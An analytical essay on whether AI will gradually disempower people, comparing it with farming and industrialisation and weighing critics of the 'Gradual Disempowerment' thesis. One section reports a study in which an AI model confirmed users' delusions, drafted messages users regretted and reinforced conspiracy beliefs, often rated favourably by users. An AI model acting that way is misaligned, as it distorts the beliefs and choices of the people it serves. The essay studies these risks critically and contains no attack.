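Jedlička also doubts the prediction in *Gradual Disempowerment* that disempowerment would be "global and permanent". The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States and has stronger protection for workers, while the Chinese government controls both the companies and the public debate. He therefore expects several paths, some with backlash or open conflict. People may even react so strongly to the expectation of superhuman AI that they change its development before it arrives, which he calls a "social singularity".

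Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-assisted police to detect and stop unrest before it becomes dangerous. Duvenaud suggests that protest itself could end political freedom. Governments can tolerate protests now because most people have to go to work the next day. If 30% or 40% of the population had no job and plenty of time to block roads, he thinks a government would either crack down or collapse. Countries that adopt AI slowly may also come under pressure from faster rivals, as Japan did when American steamships arrived.

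These replies describe how resistance could fail but don't show that it would. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that some paths could end in the disempowerment he criticizes. The historical cases suggest that timing matters a great deal. Screenwriters could bargain because studios still needed their scripts. Resistance therefore has its best chance early, when the harm is still small and warnings are easiest to dismiss.

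Other critics dispute the assumption in *Gradual Disempowerment* that today's institutions are "fairly aligned" with what people want. In a 2014 study of 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page concluded that a majority of citizens generally lost when it disagreed with economic elites or organized interests. People may also be less able to notice trouble than the paper assumes. The share of American adults in the lowest bands of reading ability rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. If citizens already have little influence, plans that rely on them to protect it will fail.

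Kulveit and colleagues take no position on whether present institutions are just, and they do not claim that these institutions always satisfy people. They assume only that people have some influence that AI could remove. People have some influence even under a government that ignores its voters on most questions, because it still needs nurses and soldiers. Where institutions are already worse, people are more likely to lose their influence, because fewer of them can see the loss coming and stop it, but they also have less to lose. The argument fails if ordinary citizens have no influence at all, because AI would then have none to remove.

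### Conversations with one AI model

Evidence about whole economies will take years to collect, but researchers can already study what happens to individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

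They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An AI model might convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might pressure her into judging that jobs matter more than wildlife, when that is not her own view. Or she might send a public comment it wrote for her that misstates her position.

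A transcript rarely reveals what a person really values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for these three kinds of distortion. One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model graded the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential. Severe cases include an assistant confirming a user's delusion about a government plot and a user handing over many decisions in different parts of life.

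| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against her own values | 0.018% |
| A severely vulnerable user, for example in an acute crisis | About 0.3% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in talk about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
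| The same, in talk about health or about society and culture | About 5% each |
| The same, in software development | Under 1% |

These shares are small, but AI companies handle a great many conversations. At 100 million a day, 0.076% is 76,000. In the most serious cases, some users sent romantic messages that Claude had written for them and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others came to believe in elaborate conspiracies, and some of them ended relationships as a result. Most in this second group never expressed regret.

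In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were lower than average only when there were signs that the user had acted against her values or adopted a judgment that was not hers. A company that trained its models simply to please users could therefore make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers in training and found that it did little to encourage or discourage such behavior.

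The proportion of rated conversations with these risks rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released new models. But the rise was gradual, and people may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different users may have begun to leave ratings.

The study also covers only one company's product, and it analyzes each conversation alone, so it misses anyone who regretted a decision later and never mentioned it to Claude. The first filter lost about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. More than 95% of the grades were within one level of a human's grade, which is not a very strict test on a four-level scale. The figures are more useful as a rough guide to where the risk is concentrated than as exact rates.

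Sharma and colleagues also say their definition of disempowerment concerns outcomes rather than capacities, so the study does not measure lost options. The woman who sent the wrong comment about the forest counts as disempowered even though she could still have written her own. A sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars because he has GPS is not disempowered in their sense, although he has lost an option he would miss if the satellites failed. Likewise, a whole population could see the world accurately and act on its own values, yet have no influence over its government.

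Sharma and colleagues suggest a connection, though their study did not test it. Before AI systems compete with people directly, people who work with AI will compete with people who work without it. If those who use AI produce more but often end up saying things they do not believe, their output could still spread through the economy and culture.

### Whether options matter in themselves

The simplest reason to want options is that plans go wrong. Suppose a guardian gives people lives worth 90, while self-government gives them lives worth 80. Each century there is a 2% chance that the guardian turns cruel, after which life is worth 10 and nobody can remove it. Self-governing people have a 10% chance per century of making a disastrous choice that also reduces the value of life to 10, but they then have a 50% chance of recovering in each later century. The expected value of their lives settles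 at about 68. The expected value under the guardian starts higher but keeps falling, and from the sixteenth century on it is lower.

This argument gives options no value of their own, and it would fail if the guardian could never go wrong. Sen's example of fasting suggests that having options would matter even then. Two people have eaten nothing all day, one because she has no food and the other because she is fasting for her religion. They are equally hungry, but the second could eat. If someone took away her food, she would still eat nothing today, but she would no longer be fasting in the same sense.

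Someone who cares only about outcomes can fairly answer that fasting is itself a valuable part of the outcome. But anyone who gives this answer concedes most of the point, because a full description of how well someone's life goes must then include what she could have done instead. The guardian's city would score lower on that description than it does on health statistics alone. People disagree about how much lower, and a parent who has lost a child to a preventable disease may think the difference is small.

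Wiblin asked Duvenaud whether losing control would be bad for the people who lost it or bad because the rest of the universe might go to waste. Duvenaud replied that the two concerns are basically the same, because people who stay in charge can give the universe to some other kind of being if they come to think it should belong to one. Wiblin objected that if some things are valuable whatever anyone thinks, machines might pursue them without human approval and the result could still be good. Duvenaud, who does not believe in such independent values, considered that an odd corner case. He defends human control mostly as a way to get a future that people would endorse, which gives little reason to reject a guardian who could guarantee one.

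AI executives argued publicly about a similar question in November 2026. The news site Axios reported that some of Anthropic's staff thought humanity should cede certain decisions to superintelligent AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* recounts that Alexandr Wang of Meta had already written that people should not accept a "handover" of society. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied wanting this, and his argument treats self-determination as valuable in itself. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he doubted that autocracy leads to better decisions but wrote that people should not give up self-determination even if it did, and that the same goes for government by AI.

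But more options are not always better. Abolition took away the option of owning people, and nobody should want it back. A smoker may ask a friend to hide her cigarettes because she wants one fewer option. Handing over a task can also free people to do other things, such as reading while a machine drives the car. Amodei distinguishes delegating tasks like driving or drug design to AI from letting AI govern.

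Kulveit and colleagues worry that a long series of such delegations could end in government by AI without anyone having proposed it. A city that lets AI plan its bus routes can easily take the job back while it still employs people who know how to do it. If it later hands over its budget, courts and police as well, and the last officials who did that work retire, voters would still have the legal right to take back control, but nobody would be left who could run the city for them.

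## Whether past transitions are a guide to the next one

No large society has yet handed its budget, courts and police to machines, so people often look to the transitions to farming and industry to predict what AI will do. In the Irish Examiner's *Could AI be as transformative as the emergence of agriculture?*, the environmental campaigner Tony Lowes describes a programmer friend who may lose his job to software. Lowes compares AI to the move to farming, which produced more food in total but made many lives harder and, he writes, brought inequality, disease and landlords that people had not voted for.

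Written out as an argument, the comparison looks like this:

1. Farming and industrialization harmed most of the people who lived through them, or changed what people valued.
2. The next transition, which most writers expect AI to drive, will be of the same kind.
3. Therefore it will probably harm most of the people who live through it, or change what they value.

The claim that values would change is easier to support. If Morris is even roughly right, the transitions to farming and to industry both changed what people thought about rank, wealth and women, so it would be surprising if a third transition of that size left values unchanged. But we can't infer from this whether the new values would be worse by current standards, since farming moved people away from today's values and industry moved them closer.

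### Harm before benefit

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a normal technology and compare it to earlier technological revolutions. In *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, a post on the forum LessWrong, David Manheim (2026) accepts the comparison and finds it alarming. He agrees that farming and industry brought great benefits in the long run, but thinks each began by harming the vast majority of the people it immediately affected.

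To find more cases, Manheim asked ChatGPT for the five largest technological transformations in history. Besides farming and industry, it listed writing, metalworking, and a combination of electricity, computing and telecommunications. Early writing, for example, helped palaces and temples tax people long before ordinary people had anything to read. But when Manheim first asked about the near-term effects of the five technologies, ChatGPT listed only benefits. It gave harms after he asked whether there was a plausible case that each had been bad for most people, which he admits was a leading question. The three extra cases are therefore worth investigating, but they add little evidence yet.

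Manheim also lists vaccines, modern sanitation and infection control as exceptions that helped people immediately and kept helping them. He suggests that these directly benefit the people who get them, whereas technologies that change production or coordination tend to strengthen the powerful first. A commenter disputed even sanitation, arguing that in countries that adopted it before modern farming, the population outgrew the food supply. Another reader replied that this claim needed empirical evidence. AI doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the same system can help design a vaccine and put clerks out of work.

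He puts the bad period at about 10,000 years for farming and closer to 100 for industry. If the next bad period is again a hundredth as long as the one before, it will last about a year. He warns that a short period could still be catastrophic if it included a nuclear war or engineered plagues.

Two transitions are too few to establish a trend, and the length of the harm in each is uncertain. If the method instead uses the 6,000-year recovery in European skeletons and the 60-year lag in British wages, it gives about seven months for the next bad period. One commenter thought that industrialization had made wars and genocides much worse, though others pointed to very deadly wars before it. If the bad period of industrialization lasted from 1780 to 1945, the next would last about three years, using Manheim's figure for farming. The method also ignores what ended the harm. Manheim credits London's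 sewers and the Public Health Act of 1875 with reducing deaths in industrial towns, and faster computers would not necessarily speed up legislation or construction.

On Manheim's dates, farming's bad period ended only when industrialization began, so the two are not independent examples of a technology that hurts people and then helps them. Someone who studied farming in 1700 would have found thousands of years of harm and no sign that farming itself would make up for it.

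Manheim's own forecast assumes that in 2040 transhumanists, who favor using technology to transform human life, agree that superintelligent AI has led to at least a moderately good future. On that assumption, he gives 2:1 odds, or about 67%, that people will widely agree AI was clearly harmful on balance for some period along the way. The forecast does not estimate the chance that the future will be bad. He lists several ways it could be wrong. For example, the harmful period might last only weeks, or AI might arrange an income for everyone before it eliminates their jobs.

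### How many people worked in factories

Manheim greatly overstates how many people worked in British factories in 1840, putting the share at more than a third of the population. A passage from the 1841 census report, reproduced in Vision of Britain's *Textiles*, gives 423,626 people of all ages in cotton, wool, silk and flax factories in 1839. That was roughly 2% of Great Britain's population of about 18.5 million. Even if all other factories employed as many again, the total would have been under 5%.

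The mistake probably comes from a figure for all manufacturing. The Office for National Statistics' *After 170 years of labour market change* puts manufacturing at 36% of employment in 1841. That is a share of workers, not of the population, and it includes shoemakers, tailors and others who worked at home or in small workshops. The textile factory hands were only about 7% of the 6.4 million workers in Vision of Britain's *Simplified Industrial Structure (5-way)*.

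The correction weakens the claim that industry at first harmed most of the people it affected. Most Britons never worked in a mill. They bought mill cloth, competed with the machines, or lived in the towns that grew up around the mills, and about half still lived in the countryside. Any argument that most of them lost out has to rely on disease in towns and falling pay in the hand trades.

Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, rejects the claim more directly. He finds that the first industrial revolution is "not a template" for a technology that badly damages workers' living standards, and that steam and electricity raised productivity only after a long lag. A late benefit is different from a harm, since people who gain little from a transition may still be no worse off than their parents. Diane Coyle's claim in Project Syndicate's *Will the AI Revolution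 Lead to Greater Prosperity?* is more cautious than Manheim's and much easier to defend. She argues that new technology rarely raises living standards at once and often disrupts people's lives.

### What to compare AI with

Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate a probability from a few cases. The estimate is the number of harmful cases plus one, divided by the total number of cases plus two. It depends heavily on which cases one counts.

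| Past changes counted | Harmful at first to most people affected | Estimate for the next one |
|---|---|---|
| Farming and industrialization | 2 of 2 | 75% |
| The same two, if Crafts is right about industry | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Manheim's five | 5 of 5 | 86% |
| Farming, industrialization, electricity, vaccines and sanitation | 2 of 5 | 43% |

A commenter on Manheim's post argued that electricity was a harmless transition, since it was useful as soon as people were connected and did little damage to those who had to wait. Manheim agreed that this was arguable but thought electricity by itself was a much smaller revolution.

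The choice of historical cases should depend on what AI turns out to do. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, argues that if AI replaces human labor in most areas, the closest analogues are farming and industrialization. If it only helps people do their present jobs faster, spreadsheets may be a better comparison. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project rejects comparisons with ordinary technology altogether, because it expects AI to start improving itself and soon exceed any limit people infer from its present abilities.

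Manheim acknowledges that the right comparison might be the emergence of a smarter species. That precedent is alarming because every other species of great ape is now endangered, mostly through hunting and the loss of forest to humans. Few of those humans wished the apes any harm. But the comparison is imperfect, since the apes did not design humans and could not test them beforehand.

### Who gets to judge

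People who call past transitions a success usually live long after them. *Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) describes farming as having freed humans from food scarcity, but villagers who depended on a single crop could still go hungry when it failed. *AI Civilization and the Transformation of Work* (2026) argues that industry created far more work than it destroyed and led to a sustained rise in living standards. It did in the long run, but a count of jobs at the end of the century can't show what happened to a weaver who lost his living at forty. Yglesias (2026), in *Technological progress isn’t always good*, thinks the Luddites, who smashed textile machines, were wrong, but denies that new technology must always turn out for the best.

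Hindsight can mislead critics too. Diamond knew that kings and epidemics followed the start of farming, but a family that planted a little barley beside its camp may simply have been glad of the food.

Judgments of past transitions also leave out the societies that lost. Suppose 100 bands come into contact with farming. Forty adopt it and grow, and the other 60 lose their land and disappear. Every society that later writes history then descends from a band that farmed, and its historians can truthfully say that farming made their society possible.

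Humanity's survival of the transitions to farming and industry is weak evidence that such changes are safe, because nobody would be left to look back on a transition that killed everyone. If each had carried a 50% chance of human extinction, humanity would have had only a 25% chance of surviving both, but any survivors would still look back on two transitions that humanity came through. Nobody has shown that farming or industrialization ever came close to causing extinction, but nuclear weapons, which industrial societies built, might have.

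### Reasons to expect a better result

Rich countries can now afford to support people who lose their work. Britain's handloom weavers had little to fall back on except poor relief. In 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic stopped much normal work, the British government helped pay the wages of people in 11.7 million jobs. In the United States, child poverty on the measure that counts government benefits fell to 5.2% in 2021, then rose to 12.4% in 2022 after Congress let the larger benefits expire. The country was about as rich in both years, so being able to afford support does not guarantee that people will get it.

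More people can also now vote for such protection. Mass democracy is only about two centuries old, and most earlier states were autocracies of some kind. Factory reform shows how much even a partly democratic government could do. In 1833, about 60 years after Richard Arkwright opened his first water-powered cotton mill, Parliament passed the first factory law with paid inspectors to enforce it. According to Vision of Britain, the number of children under 13 in the main textile factories fell from 55,455 in 1835 to 33,566 in 1839, while the total workforce grew by 19%. Some of this fall may not be real, since the law gave parents and employers a reason to lie about children's ages, and the 1851 census understated children's factory employment by a third (You). Still, the fall suggests that an effective law took a long time to pass but worked quickly once it was in place.

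But democracy is not secure. At the end of 2024, autocracies outnumbered democracies for the first time in two decades, by 91 to 88, according to the V-Dem Institute, which rates countries' political systems.

People today also try to foresee the effects of new technology. One of Manheim's commenters noted that whole industries now try to anticipate future needs, though he thought they were still bad at it. The results have been mixed. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, and governments agreed to limit them in 1987. Doctors warned about leaded gasoline in the 1920s, but the last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021. AI seems closer to leaded gasoline than to CFCs in that companies and governments gain a great deal from it and have no simple substitute.

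Countries can coordinate far more easily than stone-age bands could. Diplomats can meet within hours, and governments can use satellites to check some of each other's promises. But governments that can make agreements may still lack the will to keep them going. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, for example, expired in February 2026.

### Reasons to expect a worse result

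Farming took thousands of years to spread, and industry took generations. According to Makrehchi's *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), personal computers had reached about 10% of the world's population by the mid-1990s, and the internet took about 25 years to reach half of it. Generative AI gained hundreds of millions of users within one or two years of its release. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (IMF, 2025) predicts that AI will affect productivity sooner than earlier technologies did.

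Counting users can exaggerate the speed of change, because someone who asks a chatbot for recipes has not changed how she earns her living. Garfinkel finds that past technologies usually transformed societies very gradually because they faced many obstacles. Rapid change could shorten the harm, but it is most dangerous if AI displaces workers quickly while schools, courts and welfare systems adapt at their usual pace. A weaver's son could grow up knowing that his father's trade was finished, but a 50-year-old accountant who loses her work in two years has to retrain herself.

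A more basic difference is that AI might replace workers without creating a need for other workers. Cotton mills ruined handloom weavers but still needed people to mind the machines, keep the accounts and build the railways. A machine that can do nearly any job could also do most of the new jobs it creates. So far the evidence for this is limited. Lowes reports that larger finance and technology firms are cutting back-office and graduate roles, while small Irish firms have adopted AI without dramatic changes in staff. Ireland's finance ministry considers 63% of the country's jobs exposed to AI, but that includes jobs that AI makes easier. Makrehchi expects AI to automate tasks within jobs and leave people with judgment and oversight. That is plausible only while people remain better at those tasks or more trusted to do them.

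Manheim thinks small effects on jobs today are weak evidence about later effects. Farming's first effect was more food, and industry's first effects included jobs and cheap goods, while much of the harm came later. He is right that early benefits do not rule out later damage, but many technologies that began well have stayed useful, so early benefits are not evidence of later damage either.

Finally, the damage might be permanent. Farming was hard to reverse because populations had grown too large for foraging, yet later people could still depose their kings and learn to control disease. MacAskill's machine-enforced constitution would prevent such later corrections. No government has built anything like it, so the evidence that the next transition would differ in this way is mostly theoretical. Publishing the files that make up an AI model is a smaller example of an irreversible step, because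 anyone can copy them and the company cannot recall the copies. Those copies keep the technology in the world, but they may also make it harder for any single ruler to control.

### Whether disruption becomes governable

Makrehchi is more hopeful about institutions. In his view, no past transition was a complete break with what came before, because people eventually brought each one under control with new norms and institutions. He cites writing, the printing press, the Black Death, the exchange of crops, animals and diseases that followed Columbus, industrialization, nuclear weapons and the internet.

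Some of these are strange examples of success. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to half of Europe's population. European diseases, war and forced labor destroyed most of the Indigenous population of the Americas after 1492, a change that Makrehchi describes as "absorbed within evolving state and market dynamics." Those states and markets were mainly the conquerors', which shows that a disruption can become governable without the people it ruined having any part in the government.

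The Black Death also shows how much a society's adjustment can depend on the value of labor. So many people died that the surviving workers could demand higher wages. In 1351 the English Parliament tried to hold wages at their old level, but many landlords needed workers badly enough to pay more. AI could instead make labor less valuable. If a machine can do a laborer's job for less, employers have no reason to oppose or break a law that holds wages down.

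If Kulveit and colleagues are right that states and economies serve people largely because they need them, most of Makrehchi's cases are a poor guide to a world in which machines do the work. Nuclear weapons are a better case for him, because governments limited their use out of fear of each other's missiles, without pressure from a labor market. Similar fear might lead governments to agree to limit dangerous AI. But such an agreement would protect a country's citizens mainly from foreign governments, and two rulers could respect it while each ignored the people at home.

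The history of child factory labor gives even more reason to hope that people without power will be treated well. Children could not vote, and employers wanted their labor cheap and unregulated, but adults with more influence restricted it, partly out of concern for the children. This shows that a group without bargaining power can gain protection if someone with power cares about it. If AI took influence away from nearly everyone, far fewer people would be able to help.

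Makrehchi expects AI's typical effects to be governable but thinks it carries a risk of extreme outcomes without precedent, so he does not treat the historical record as a guarantee. His reassurance therefore applies best to disruptions that institutions survive, which are not the ones pessimists fear most.

### Evidence that would change the estimate

The most useful new evidence would come from studying more past transitions. If skeletons and household records showed that writing, iron and electrification each made life worse for most people at first, Manheim's pattern would rest on five measured cases instead of two disputed ones, and the estimate of early harm should rise. If they showed that electrification had helped most people within a few years, the estimate should fall, at least for technologies that spread without forcing many people off their land or out of their trades.

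Better evidence on Britain could also change the estimate. It should go up if corrected wage and height data showed that most families, not just weavers and the urban poor, were worse off in 1840 than in 1780. It should go down if Crafts's more favorable account held up after historians allowed for longer working hours and disease.

Historians could also compare how long societies took to deal with a harm once they knew about it. Thirteen years passed between the warning about CFCs and the treaty, and nearly a century between the warnings about leaded gasoline and the end of its sale. If such delays had shortened over time across many cases, that would be more reason to trust institutions to keep up with AI. Makrehchi proposes a similar test for the present, in which AI resembles earlier technologies if schools, labor markets and law adapt within years, but not if it overwhelms them within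 months.

Oil states offer some evidence of how governments act when they need their people's work less. A commenter suggested to Manheim that modern democracies might handle AI as Norway handled its oil. Manheim replied that oil makes up a far smaller share of Norway's economy than in the countries it harmed most, though he agreed that good institutions matter. Norway was also a democracy before it found oil, and its government still taxes ordinary workers.

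Kuwait depends on oil much more heavily. It gives a government job to most citizens who want one, and its citizens live about as long as people in many rich countries. But in 2024 its emir dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution. Equatorial Guinea also became rich from oil, yet many of its people remained poor under a president who has ruled since 1979. If a careful comparison found that most oil-dependent states looked after their people, the estimate of material harm from AI should fall. The estimate for loss of power should fall only if the comparison also found that most of these states let their people vote them out.
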